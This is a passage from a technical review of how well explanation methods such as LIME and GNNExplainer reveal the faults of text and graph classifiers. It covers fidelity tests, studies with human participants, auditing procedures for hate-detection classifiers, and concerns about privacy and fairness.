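Each graph in the example contains red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node. The label depends on whether there are more blue nodes than red ones. The first part of the network counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node as its explanation if there are more blue nodes than red, and the green node otherwise. The second part sees only the selected node and decodes the label from its colour. The predictions are always right, but the explanation never shows the red and blue nodes that determined them.

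This can happen in ordinary training. One type of network reached 98.9% accuracy on these graphs while giving such explanations. Azzolin and colleagues also deliberately trained networks to give irrelevant explanations, to test whether fidelity measures would reject them. For molecules that cause mutations, a version of Fid+ rejected only about 5% of these explanations.

They propose a stricter measure, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It keeps the explanation fixed, adds back different parts of the rest of the graph, and records the largest change in the prediction. A sufficient explanation should preserve the label whatever else is present. With 50 attempts per graph, EST rejected 94% to 97% of the irrelevant explanations for the molecules, but only about half of those for the coloured graphs.

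GNNExplainer explains a classifier that is already trained, so the two cannot develop a code of this kind. EST can still reveal faults in GNNExplainer's explanations that Fid− misses. In the four-neighbour example, the single hateful neighbour had a perfect Fid− under silencing. Adding back only the two harmless neighbours makes the messages cancel, and the probability of "hateful" falls to 0.45. This changes the label, so EST rejects the explanation. It accepts the explanation with both hateful neighbours, because the label stays "hateful" whichever harmless neighbours are added.

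EST has two weaknesses. It can reject a faithful explanation because the classifier reacts unpredictably to an unusual partial graph. It also can't detect irrelevant neighbours, since they don't make an explanation less sufficient, so a list of all 290 neighbours would pass.

### Replacing messages with noise

Di Mauro and colleagues describe several methods for reducing the mismatch between partial graphs and the classifier's training data. These methods retrain the classifier on damaged graphs, fine-tune it, or remove connections at random instead of all at once. Retraining has the same drawback as it does for text, since it tests a different classifier from the original.

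Luo and colleagues instead change how an explainer weakens a message. GNNExplainer multiplies each message by a mask value, which also shrinks the message. Every connection starts with a mask value of 0.5, which reduces a message's squared length to a quarter of the original, and the loss accumulates from layer to layer. A change in the prediction may then come from the missing information or just from unusually small numbers. Even when Luo and colleagues masked graphs according to the known correct explanation, the network's internal vectors moved well away from those for the original graph.

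Their method, NICE, mixes the message with random noise of the same length:

new message = √ρ · message + √(1 − ρ) · noise

At ρ = 1 the message is intact, and at ρ = 0 it is pure noise. In between, its squared length stays the same on average. The method works in two stages:

1. It searches for the smallest amount of restored information that keeps the original label probable despite the noise.
2. It moves from full noise to that point and gives each connection credit for how much it helped to restore the prediction.

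Across the eight whole-graph datasets, NICE improved on the best competing method by 8.67% in average recall of the correct connections and by 7.57% in AUC, a measure of ranking quality. Both measures compare the selected connections with a known answer, so the earlier doubts about planted shapes also apply here. Luo and colleagues also report that the connections NICE selects preserve the classifier's predictions better.

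In hate detection, a noise message with a normal length but a random direction may not resemble anything a real user would send, so the classifier could still react to it unpredictably. NICE also changes messages while leaving the connections in place, so it measures what a neighbour's message contributed. To find out what would happen if the user had never followed that neighbour, an analyst still has to delete the connection and run the classifier again.

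## Do the explanations help people find a classifier's faults?

LIME has helped people find faults that look absurd once pointed out, such as a classifier that recognises posts about atheism by their message headers. LIME and similar methods helped little or not at all in later experiments that used less obvious faults or asked people to predict what a classifier would do. Studies of graph explanations have mostly asked people whether they like the explanations, or used simulated users instead of people.

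### Faults that are easy to recognise

Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 paper also tested LIME with people. In one experiment, crowd workers compared two classifiers that sort newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity. One had learned from the original posts, whose headers and author names reveal the group. For example, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The other had learned from a cleaned version without many of these clues. The researchers also tested both classifiers on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects.

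| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who looked only at the newsgroup accuracy would choose the wrong classifier. The workers saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions on up to six posts, with up to six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The experiment had four versions, with 100 workers each. Workers were good at picking the cleaned classifier in all four, and did best with LIME and submodular pick.

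They also did well with a cruder method that removes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes, so people didn't need a very precise explanation to find this fault. No group chose from the posts and predictions alone, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the explanations helped. But Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people read many mistakes on the same newsgroup data without noticing its problems.

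Other workers improved the original classifier by choosing words to remove. In the first round, ten workers each saw ten explanations, each made up of ten words, and marked the words that seemed irrelevant. The researchers retrained the classifier once per worker, leaving out the words that worker had marked, and showed each new classifier's explanations to five more workers. After a third round they had 250 classifiers. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, and accuracy on the web pages rose even though the workers never saw those pages.

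In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without LIME's explanations and then with them. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group saw the photographs twice without explanations, so some of this change may have come from the second viewing.

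In all three experiments, the researchers knew the fault beforehand, and participants needed no special knowledge to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism or that snow doesn't make a dog a wolf. It is harder to judge the words "fam" and "girlfriend", which LIME listed for hateful users whom Das and colleagues' text classifier missed. They could be reasonable evidence that a user is harmless or accidents of the training data, and the list doesn't show which.

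### Predicting what the classifier will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output for a new text, including when that output is wrong. Researchers call this property simulatability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured it with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They used two tests:

- In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again.
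- In the counterfactual test, students saw a case, the classifier's output and an altered version of the case. They predicted the output for the altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original output.

Half of the classifier's predictions on the chosen cases were wrong, so students couldn't do well just by giving the correct label. This makes the tests unusually relevant to error analysis.

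Students correctly predicted the classifier's output on sentences from film reviews 62.7% of the time before they saw explanations. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.6 to +10.6. None of the four other methods gave a clear improvement on text either. When the classifier used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, LIME raised students' accuracy by 11.3 points, with an interval from 2.4 to 20.1.

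The intervals for tables and text overlap a great deal, and the text result doesn't rule out a useful benefit, so these results don't justify concluding that LIME works for tables and fails for text. The result for tables is also less certain than it looks, because Hase and Bansal compared five methods on two kinds of data. If none of the methods had any effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one result this strong about 13% of the time.

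One of their examples shows how an explanation can fail. The classifier rated this sentence positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." It rated an altered version negative: "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events." LIME's explanation of the first sentence listed five words, each with a weight below 0.04, and a constant of 0.91. These included the three words that changed, but their small weights suggest that changing these words would hardly affect the prediction. After students saw explanations from the various methods, only 7 of 13 responses were correct. An analyst who sees a large constant and tiny weights should suspect that LIME hasn't found what the prediction depends on.

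Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. LIME had the highest average rating for text, 4.78 out of 7, although it had hardly improved their predictions. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that better-rated explanations led to more correct answers. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing what people learned from an explanation.

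### Comparing classifiers without an obvious flaw

Crowd workers had easily told the two newsgroup classifiers apart. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, set a similar task using classifiers with less obvious faults. For product reviews, they stopped training one neural network too early, so its macro F1 was 0.81 instead of 0.90. For abstracts of scientific papers, they trained the worse network on only a few narrow topics, so its macro F1 was 0.85 instead of 0.94.

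The study had 367 participants for the reviews and 121, mostly students in relevant subjects, for the abstracts. They did three tasks:

1. Participants saw one text with the top three words for each network highlighted and chose the more reasonable network.
2. They saw only the top three words behind a confident prediction and guessed the text's class. They scored points for guessing the class the network had predicted, even if it was wrong.
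3. They saw an uncertain prediction, its probability, and the top words for and against it, and guessed the true class without seeing the text.

Confident answers scored 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and unsure answers scored 0.5 if correct and −0.5 if wrong. The table compares LIME with randomly chosen words.

| Task | Reviews: LIME | Reviews: random | Abstracts: LIME | Abstracts: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
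| choose the better network | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| guess the predicted class, network right | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| guess the predicted class, network wrong | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| guess the true class, network right | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| guess the true class, network wrong | −0.45 | −0.43 | −0.34 | −0.30 |

LIME's scores for choosing the better network were close to zero. On the reviews, no method did significantly better than random words. The results may differ from those of the newsgroup experiment partly because these participants had little evidence, judging a pair of networks from one text and three words per network. An undertrained network also has no word like "Posting" that would reveal its fault.

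LIME was the best of the nine methods at conveying which class the network had predicted, and it did nearly as well when the prediction was wrong. This helps an analyst who wants to know what supported an error, but it can mislead someone who has to decide whether a prediction is an error, because LIME finds words that make a wrong label look right.

The task with uncertain predictions most resembles that decision. Participants given LIME's words scored about the same as those given random words. In both cases, they tended to follow the network's prediction, which helped them when it was right and misled them when it was wrong.

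### Finding a fault that nobody has named

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether people can discover an unexpected fault. They trained image classifiers to rely on an irrelevant signal (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). To confirm that a classifier relied on the signal, they added it to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes, and counted the classifier as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with the signal.

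About 200 people, half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, then judged classifiers of dog breeds. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible irrelevant signals. Participants saw either predictions alone or predictions with one of three kinds of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use. Only one kind of explanation helped participants detect the fault, and only when they had been warned and the signal was visible. That kind measures how much a classifier depends on a concept that the user names in advance, such as stripes.

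Adebayo and colleagues tested image classifiers and did not test LIME, but one cause of the failure also applies to LIME. On images without the irrelevant signal, the explanations for faulty and normal classifiers were too similar to reveal the fault reliably. Similarly, LIME lists only words that occur in the text it explains. If a classifier flags anyone who mentions a certain radio host, and 2% of users do, an analyst who reads explanations for ten random users has an 82% chance of never seeing the host's name.

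Some methods also made the opposite error, highlighting the irrelevant signal even when the classifier did not depend on it. This could lead an analyst to repair a fault that doesn't exist. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a suspected visible fault if the analyst examines inputs that contain it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing how well explainers reveal unknown faults of this kind, and concludes, more optimistically, that some may be effective. Such a score can show that the explanations contain traces of a fault, but not whether a person would notice them.

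### Simulated users

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often simulate them. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other. In the test data, it was equally common in both. They then trained pairs of classifiers that did equally well on the validation data but differed by at least five points on the test data. A simulated user distrusted every artificial word in an explanation and chose the classifier with fewer predictions that depended on them. Over 800 runs, LIME combined with submodular pick led to the right choice most often.

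This shows that LIME's explanations contained information about which classifier was better. But the simulated user recognised every artificial word it encountered as irrelevant, which may be the hardest step for real people.

*GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) used similar tests for graph classifiers. The method explains a node's label by listing features, such as words, instead of neighbours. It collects the classifier's outputs for all nodes within a few steps of that node and selects the features most strongly related to those outputs. It can detect nonlinear relationships that LIME's linear formula would miss.

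Huang and colleagues added ten meaningless features to two networks of scientific papers. GraphLIME and GNNExplainer almost never listed these features, while LIME usually listed between one and four. The researchers treat this as a success for GraphLIME and GNNExplainer, but a faithful explanation should include the features if the classifier relied on them. In another of their tests, a simulated user chooses between two classifiers by picking the one whose explanations contain fewer meaningless features, which works only if explanations include the meaningless features a classifier relies on. GraphLIME did best in this test, and LIME and GNNExplainer were only slightly better than guessing.

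Another test marked 30% of the features as untrustworthy and measured how well simulated users could tell which predictions to trust. With ten features per explanation, GraphLIME had an F1 of 95.3 on one network, LIME 89.3 and GNNExplainer 77.6. These scores aren't comparable, because the simulated users followed different rules. With GNNExplainer, they rejected a prediction if the explanation listed even one untrustworthy feature. With the other two, they rejected it only if removing the untrustworthy features changed the output of a simple approximating model. Ten features chosen at random would include an untrustworthy one 97% of the time, so users following the GNNExplainer rule would reject many sound predictions. None of these tests measured whether a list of influential neighbours helps anyone.

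More recent work lets trained models take the place of people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to predict the outputs of the first, and scores explanations by how much they improve its accuracy:

simulatability = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

The second model has the same architecture as the first, so it may be able to use patterns that no person would see. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that large language models in this role can instead bypass the explanations. A language model that reads a film review can often guess a sentiment classifier's output from the review alone, so high accuracy is weak evidence of the explanation's quality.

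### Studying a graph classifier's errors in groups

An analyst who starts from a single explanation may mistake a coincidence for a pattern. *GNNLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) is a visual tool that starts from groups of errors. It shows which properties the misclassified nodes share, such as their true label or the labels of the nearest training nodes, before the analyst opens individual cases. It also compares the graph network with a model that uses only the nodes' features and one that uses only their connections. For a classifier of hateful users, this would mean comparing the combined model with one based on posts alone and one based on the users' connections alone.

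Two of the tool's co-authors carried out case studies. In one, a graph classifier sorted a network of 7,650 products, linked if the same customers had bought them, into eight categories with 91% accuracy. However, it misclassified at least 150 of the 331 products in one category. The analyst first suspected that the category had too few training examples, but the classifier did well on another category with similarly few. The two categories differed in the labels of nearby training products. In the well-classified category, most of the nearest training products shared the product's label in 355 of 369 cases, compared with 67 of 331 in the other category.

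This comparison includes a base rate, which Das and colleagues' count of hateful neighbours lacked. It still shows only a correlation, and the analyst's proposed remedy, giving the category more weight in training, was not tested.

The other co-author studied a citation network of 2,810 papers and found a group of errors that seemed to come from the papers' words. One paper was labelled "Neural Networks", but the classifier chose "Probabilistic Methods". The paper's most prominent words were "markov", "model" and "chain". After reading it, the analyst concluded that the classifier was right and the label was wrong, so an explanation of the supposed error would have described a correct prediction. Three neighbouring entries had the same problem.

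GNNLens can also display GNNExplainer's results. For a misclassified product, these included neighbours with other labels, which Jin and colleagues take as support for their diagnosis. The support is weak, because GNNExplainer tends to select neighbours that make the predicted label more probable, and when the prediction is wrong, these will often have other labels. The comparison between categories is much better evidence.

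Twelve outside experts then watched a demonstration of the product case, tried the same workflow and rated the tool from 1 to 5. On average they gave it 4.25 for identifying patterns of error, 3.92 for analysing causes and 3.67 for ease of learning and use. Jin and colleagues didn't score the experts' diagnoses for correctness or compare them with diagnoses made without the tool. The ratings are therefore evidence that experts would welcome such a tool, but not that it leads them to the right cause.

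### Turning graph explanations into prose

*Designing Graph Neural Networks in Compliance with the European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) found that GNNExplainer's picture of everything within two steps of a user's node was practically impossible to make out. A picture of only the direct neighbours was clear but perhaps too simple to explain the prediction.

*GraphXAIN* (Cedro and Martens, 2024) replaces or supplements the picture with a written account. The method runs GNNExplainer, keeps the seven most important features and a subgraph of seven nodes, and gives these to the language model GPT-4o along with the data and the prediction. GPT-4o then writes a short story about why the classifier made its prediction. In a survey, 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The table shows five of them.

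| Quality | GNNExplainer's output | Written account | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| understandable | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| gives insight | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| convincing | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| increases trust in the prediction | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| gives confidence in the prediction | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

The written account alone was significantly more understandable and convincing than GNNExplainer's output, but the differences in insight, trust and confidence could have been due to chance. The combination was significantly better on all eight qualities. Participants did not have to predict what the classifier would do or find a fault in it, so the survey shows only that they felt they understood more.

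There is a specific reason to doubt that they did. GPT-4o was instructed to suggest why each feature pushed the prediction in a certain direction, drawing on outside knowledge. Because GNNExplainer's importance scores have no sign, GPT-4o has to guess the direction, and some of its guesses in the published examples conflict. In one set of examples, the classifier predicts whether a basketball player earns a high salary. GPT-4o wrote that small forwards often earn more when explaining a high prediction, but that the same position is less often associated with a high salary when explaining a low one. In the film examples, it explained one high predicted rating by low box-office revenue, which it took as a hint of artistic value, and another by strong revenue.

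A reader who saw only one of these accounts would have no reason to object to it. If a classifier missed a hateful user, a language model could just as easily explain why the user's friendships or vocabulary seem harmless, whether or not the classifier relied on them. One could test whether such accounts add understanding by asking readers to predict the classifier's output after a change to the user's posts or connections. One could also mix in accounts written from randomly chosen neighbours. If readers found those equally convincing, the good ratings would come from the writing.

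Text can also make an explanation easier to check. *GnnXemplar* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules that describe how a graph classifier treats a group of similar nodes. An invented rule for fraud detection might describe accounts with more than ten transactions a week, an average amount below $100, and neighbours that mostly trade at a different frequency. The language model first writes each rule as a short program, which the system runs on held-out nodes. The language model revises any rule that disagrees with the classifier too often, then translates the final rules into ordinary language. In a study with 60 participants, people preferred these texts to pictures of subgraphs. The study again measured preference, but an analyst can also test a rule by applying it to new accounts and counting how often it predicts the classifier's output.

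## What can an auditor conclude from these explanations?

An audit examines a classifier to support a claim about how it behaves in general. LIME and GNNExplainer explain one prediction at a time, so an auditor also needs other evidence, and how much depends on the claim.

### Three claims and the evidence each needs

The narrowest claim an auditor can make is about a single case, for example that a radio host's name led the classifier to flag a particular user. The auditor can test this by deleting the name and running the classifier again, then doing the same with other words that occur about as often. If only deleting the name makes the predicted probability of a flag much lower, the claim holds for this user.

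To claim that the classifier relies on the host's name in general, an auditor needs a random sample of users who mention the host, including those the classifier didn't flag. Adding up explanations isn't enough. Sahoo and Mishra (2026) point out in *GRAFT* that a summary of a whole class depends on which nodes one includes and how one combines their scores.

Sahoo and Mishra's own method picks ten nodes per class that differ as much as possible in the network's internal vectors. It uses Integrated Gradients to calculate how much each feature contributed to each prediction, then averages the absolute contributions. To test the method, they gave an artificial feature to 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the other nodes, and trained new networks. The method ranked this feature among the top three for that class in all 11 combinations of dataset and network. But the feature also appeared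 in the summary of at least one other class every time, and absolute values don't show which label a feature supports. If a graph classifier takes doc2vec vectors as input, the method would rank coordinates that have no names.

Explanations of individual predictions cannot establish the broadest claim, that a classifier is fit for use. That depends on its error rates, the harm from each kind of error and how common hateful users are on the platform, none of which the explanations contain. In Ahmed and colleagues' Twitter data, where 11% of the labelled users were hateful, the best graph classifier caught 76.8% of the hateful users and wrongly flagged 11.1% of the normal ones. On a platform with 10,000 users, of whom 2% are hateful, the same error rates would produce about 154 correct flags and about 1,090 wrong ones, so only 12% of the flagged users would be hateful.

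Das and colleagues made a small check of this kind. They used AGNN to label the users in their Gab network month by month, then read the posts of ten users it had flagged and found that eight of those users were hateful. With so few cases, the true share of hateful users among those flagged could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

### Comparing the two kinds of output

| | LIME | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|
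| What gets a score | words in the user's own posts | connections around the user |
| Sign | positive or negative | none |
| Unit | approximate change in probability | how much of the connection the search kept, from 0 to 1 |
| Meaning of a score near zero | little effect on average | little effect, or evidence against the label |

A LIME weight of 0.3 and a GNNExplainer score of 0.3 are not comparable, so an auditor can't use them to decide whether words or neighbours mattered more.

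Das and colleagues also applied the two methods to different classifiers, LIME to the text classifier and GNNExplainer to AGNN. On Gab, AGNN also relied heavily on users' own text, and neither list shows which words influenced it. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from the two lists that AGNN ignored the misleading words and relied on the neighbours instead.

The explanations also leave out the neighbours' words. A neighbour affects the prediction through a vector that summarises all of their posts. An annotator may label that neighbour hateful because of three posts that hardly affected the vector. A neighbour can therefore be hateful and influence the prediction without the hatefulness explaining the influence.

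### How many errors to read

If a fault causes a share q of a classifier's errors, an auditor who reads n randomly chosen errors will see no example of it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If the fault causes 5% of errors and the auditor reads 20, this probability is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| Share of errors the fault causes | Chance that 20 cases all miss it | Cases needed for a 95% chance of including it |
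|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 20% | 1% | 14 |

(The formula assumes many more errors than the auditor reads. In a small test set, the chance of missing the fault is somewhat lower.)

An auditor may also not recognise a fault from a single example. They would probably want to see it at least twice before suspecting a pattern, and a sample of 20 cases contains two or more examples of a fault that affects 5% of cases only 26% of the time. Estimates of how common a fault is are also rough. If three of 20 errors involve coded language, the true share could be anything from 3% to 38%.

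Small samples are normal in error analysis. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ten papers with error analyses, which each examined 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total. Das and colleagues examined at most 20 users in each group.

A larger sample doesn't help if it contains only errors. Wu and colleagues show this with a model that answers questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia paragraph. Several researchers believed that other names of the same kind easily distracted the model, so that it might pick the wrong person when asked who did something. This description fit 192 errors, 5.7% of the model's total. But such distractors hardly lowered its accuracy overall. It answered 79% of questions correctly when they were present, compared with 80% of all questions whose answer was a name, date or similar item.

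Wu and colleagues then tested the 192 errors by replacing each wrongly chosen answer with a meaningless symbol. The model switched to the correct answer in 48% of cases, switched to another wrong answer in 29%, and selected the symbol in 23%. So distractors caused many of these errors, even though they usually didn't mislead the model. An auditor needs the earlier result to judge the model in general and this one to explain particular cases.

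### When explainers disagree

Auditors who run a second explainer often get a different list of important features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had experienced this. They also compared six methods, including LIME, on an LSTM that sorts news sentences by topic. For each sentence, they took each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of these words had the same rank in both lists.

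That measure is strict, because two lists with the same words shifted by one place would score zero. A less strict measure, the rank correlation over all words, was still only 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods, where 1 means identical rankings. Overlap between lists should also be compared with chance, since two random lists of 11 words from a 44-word sentence would share about a quarter of their words.

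Krishna and colleagues then showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Agreement between two lists doesn't prove that they are right, and disagreement doesn't prove that either is wrong, because a classifier can react differently to the deletions LIME makes and to the tiny changes a gradient method measures. *Disagreement in Graph Neural Network Explanation Methods*, a student project by Goel, Maladkar and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin, compared six explainers on networks of scientific papers. Most of them, including GNNExplainer, chose sets of nodes with little overlap. Three agreed with one another, but only because they returned every neighbour that the classifier could use. The project looked only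 at correctly classified nodes, so its results don't show whether explainers disagree more about errors.

A second explainer is most useful if it works differently from the first. Integrated Gradients is a reasonable choice for a graph classifier because it has no random starting point. In a benchmark from *Measuring What Matters* (2026), it scored 0.87 for the pertinence of the connections it highlighted when explaining node labels, compared with 0.54 for GNNExplainer. If the two methods disagree, the auditor has to test both explanations on the classifier itself.

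### A checking procedure

These problems suggest the following procedure for an auditor who wants to explain a classifier's errors:

1. Write down the suspected cause in terms that another person could apply. "Few slurs" is too vague, while "fewer than 3% of posts contain a term from this list" is precise. Wu and colleagues gave experts the same published description of an error type, and the groups of errors they assembled ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of the total.
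2. Draw a random sample of errors, and match each with a correct prediction. A missed hateful user needs a hateful user whom the classifier caught, from the same platform and with a similar number of posts and connections.
3. Record the base rate. For words, this means how often a type of word occurs in all the posts. For neighbours, it means the share of hateful users in a random sample of everyone who could have affected the prediction, with neighbours one and two steps away counted separately.
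4. Mix the highlighted words and neighbours with random ones, and have at least two people label them. The labellers shouldn't know which ones the explainer chose or whether the classifier was right.
5. Repeat the explanation with several random seeds and with a second explainer. For a doc2vec classifier, convert the text into a vector several times as well. For misclassified users, run GNNExplainer once for each label.
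6. Test the suspected cause on the original classifier. Delete the highlighted items, delete the same number of random ones, and compare the changes in probability. Then swap inputs between errors and matched correct predictions.
7. Repeat the decisive test on new cases, because a pattern that someone noticed in one sample may be a coincidence.

The original labels in both halves of the sample also need checking. *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media* (2020) reports a review of 340 misclassified tweets, in which the annotators, not the classifier, had made 17% of the errors. The paper points out that this doesn't mean 17% of the whole dataset is mislabelled, because the sample contained only tweets on which the classifier and the annotators disagreed.

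For graphs, the auditor also has to specify what "delete" means, since masking a connection and removing it can give different results. *Graph Data Management and Graph Machine Learning* (2025) describes another common option, removing the features of important nodes while leaving the graph's structure intact. This tests whether a neighbour's posts mattered, separately from the connection itself. Interactive tools such as *InteractiveGNNExplainer* (2025) let an analyst edit the graph by hand and see the new prediction, which is convenient for individual cases but too slow for hundreds of them.

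### Applying the procedure to hateful users

Das and colleagues concluded that AGNN misses hateful users whose neighbours are mostly harmless. To check this, an auditor could take 60 hateful users that AGNN missed and 60 that it caught, and label ten influential and five random neighbours of each as hateful or harmless. Most of the work would be the labelling, because someone would have to read the posts of up to 1,800 people.

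Suppose that, as in the original study, seven in ten influential neighbours are hateful for the caught users and four in ten for the missed users. What these figures mean depends on how many of the random neighbours are hateful. The table gives two invented results.

| Share of hateful neighbours | Caught users | Missed users |
|---|---|---|
| among influential neighbours | 70% | 40% |
| among random neighbours, result A | 40% | 40% |
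| among random neighbours, result B | 65% | 35% |

In result A, both groups have the same share of hateful neighbours, and the difference in the top row comes from which neighbours GNNExplainer selected. In result B, the neighbourhoods themselves differ, as Das and colleagues suggest.

Result B would still be only a correlation. Das and colleagues' replacement experiment changed users' text vectors and kept their connections. The reverse experiment would keep a missed user's posts and give them the connections of a caught user. Strange combinations of posts and connections could change predictions on their own, so the auditor should also give each missed user the connections of another missed user. If 60% of the missed users become "hateful" with caught users' connections, but only 10% do with those of other missed users, the neighbourhood caused many of the misses. (Because of AGNN's attention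 weights, this result would apply only to particular combinations of text and network.)

The other conclusion was that the text classifier misses hateful users who rarely use slurs. To test this, the auditor could take hateful users the classifier caught and delete some of their posts that contain listed terms. If 50 of a user's 1,000 posts contain a listed term, deleting 31 of them lowers the share from 5% to 2%, the average for the missed users. For comparison, the auditor would instead delete 31 of the same user's other posts. If the classifier misses many more users when the posts with listed terms are deleted, it depends on frequent slurs. If not, the missed users probably differ from the caught ones in some other way, and LIME's top words may suggest what to test next.

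### Judging people by their connections

A graph classifier can flag someone largely because of the accounts connected to them. A journalist who follows extremists to report on them might be labelled "hateful" without having written anything hateful. Ahmed and colleagues suspected this kind of guilt by association in their classifier's false positives.

An auditor can estimate how many users the classifier flags by association alone without using an explainer. For each flagged user, the auditor blocks all messages from neighbours in the graph and runs the classifier again. If the label changes to "not hateful", the flag depended on the user's connections. A person then reads the posts of the users whose labels changed and counts the users who posted nothing hateful. Whether any such flag is acceptable is a moral question that the platform has to answer.

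There is a serious case for using information about communities. Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2021) point out in *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection* that communities invent code words that look harmless to outsiders. A classifier given only the text will miss people who use these words and will flag others just for how their community speaks. The best example of the benefit is the graph classifier that produced no false positives for the African-American users in Ahmed and colleagues' data.

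Mishra and colleagues also cite gains in accuracy. On one dataset of tweets, adding a representation of who follows whom raised the F1 score from 72.1% to 82.8% for sexism and from 72.3% to 75.1% for racism. A later version that included users' tweets in the graph reached 84.4% and 79.5%. The gain for racism is doubtful, though, because according to Ahmed and colleagues, all 1,972 racist tweets in the original dataset came from nine users. A model that recognised those nine would have scored well without learning anything about communities. Mishra and colleagues themselves warn that models can score well this way on datasets with few authors, and that sampling abusive comments from closely connected users makes homophily look more useful than it is.

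They raise further objections:

- Purpose: they prefer systems that use community information to judge comments over systems that judge users. A platform might otherwise bar people for past abuse, even from conversations meant to repair the harm. In Das and colleagues' analysis of Gab over time, a user whom AGNN had once labelled hateful kept that label in every later month. This may be tolerable in research, but a platform that did the same would give people no way to lose the label.
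- Observability: if people learn that a classifier is stricter with a certain community, they can report its members' harmless comments and expect the classifier to agree.
- Privacy: vectors that represent users can reveal their beliefs and social roles, so publishing the vectors or the trained model may let others identify them.

Naming influential neighbours adds to the privacy problem, because readers learn that particular people contributed to a judgement about hate. Those people had no say in it and may be harmless. The flagged user may not even know them if they are two steps away in the graph, and another run of GNNExplainer might have listed someone else. An audit report can usually give counts instead of names, but even counts can expose people in small neighbourhoods. For example, "two of this user's three connections are hateful" nearly identifies them.

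The flagged user still deserves a reason. Mishra and colleagues doubt that highlighted words alone will persuade people. They suggest choosing a reason from a fixed list, such as the platform's rules, and highlighting the part of the comment that broke the rule. This would also be a useful safeguard against guilt by association. If a moderator can't find a post by the user that broke a rule, the platform's only evidence is the user's connections to other people.

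### Are the explanations equally good for everyone?

Explanations can be less reliable for some groups of people than for others. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six explanation methods, including LIME, on five language models. Most test sentences came in pairs that differed only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". For each combination of dataset, model and method, they compared the explanations for male and female texts on measures of faithfulness, simplicity and sensitivity to small changes in the input.

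Of 5,040 comparisons, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For LIME, 57% of comparisons showed a significant difference of at least 0.2 standard deviations. The differences also appeared in models trained from scratch on perfectly balanced data, so biased training data can't be the only cause.

A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small by the usual convention, and in two of the four datasets the model's task was to identify gender, which makes a difference between male and female sentences more likely. None of the tasks was hate detection. Still, the results are a good reason to run deletion tests separately for each group. If deleting LIME's top words lowers the probability by 0.3 for users who write standard English but by only 0.05 for users of another dialect, an auditor would understand the errors affecting the first group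 far better than those affecting the second.

*Probing GNN Explainers* examined whether graph explanations preserve a classifier's unequal treatment of groups. One test, on a network of credit customers, measured the gap between two groups' chances of a positive prediction, first with the original data and then with only the quarter of connections that an explainer ranked highest. The two gaps differed by 0.019 on average for GNNExplainer and by 0.017 for randomly chosen connections, so GNNExplainer was no better than random selection at preserving the gap. But random connections also preserved the individual predictions almost perfectly, which suggests that this classifier didn't depend much on which connections it received. The test would be more informative on a classifier that depends more on its connections.

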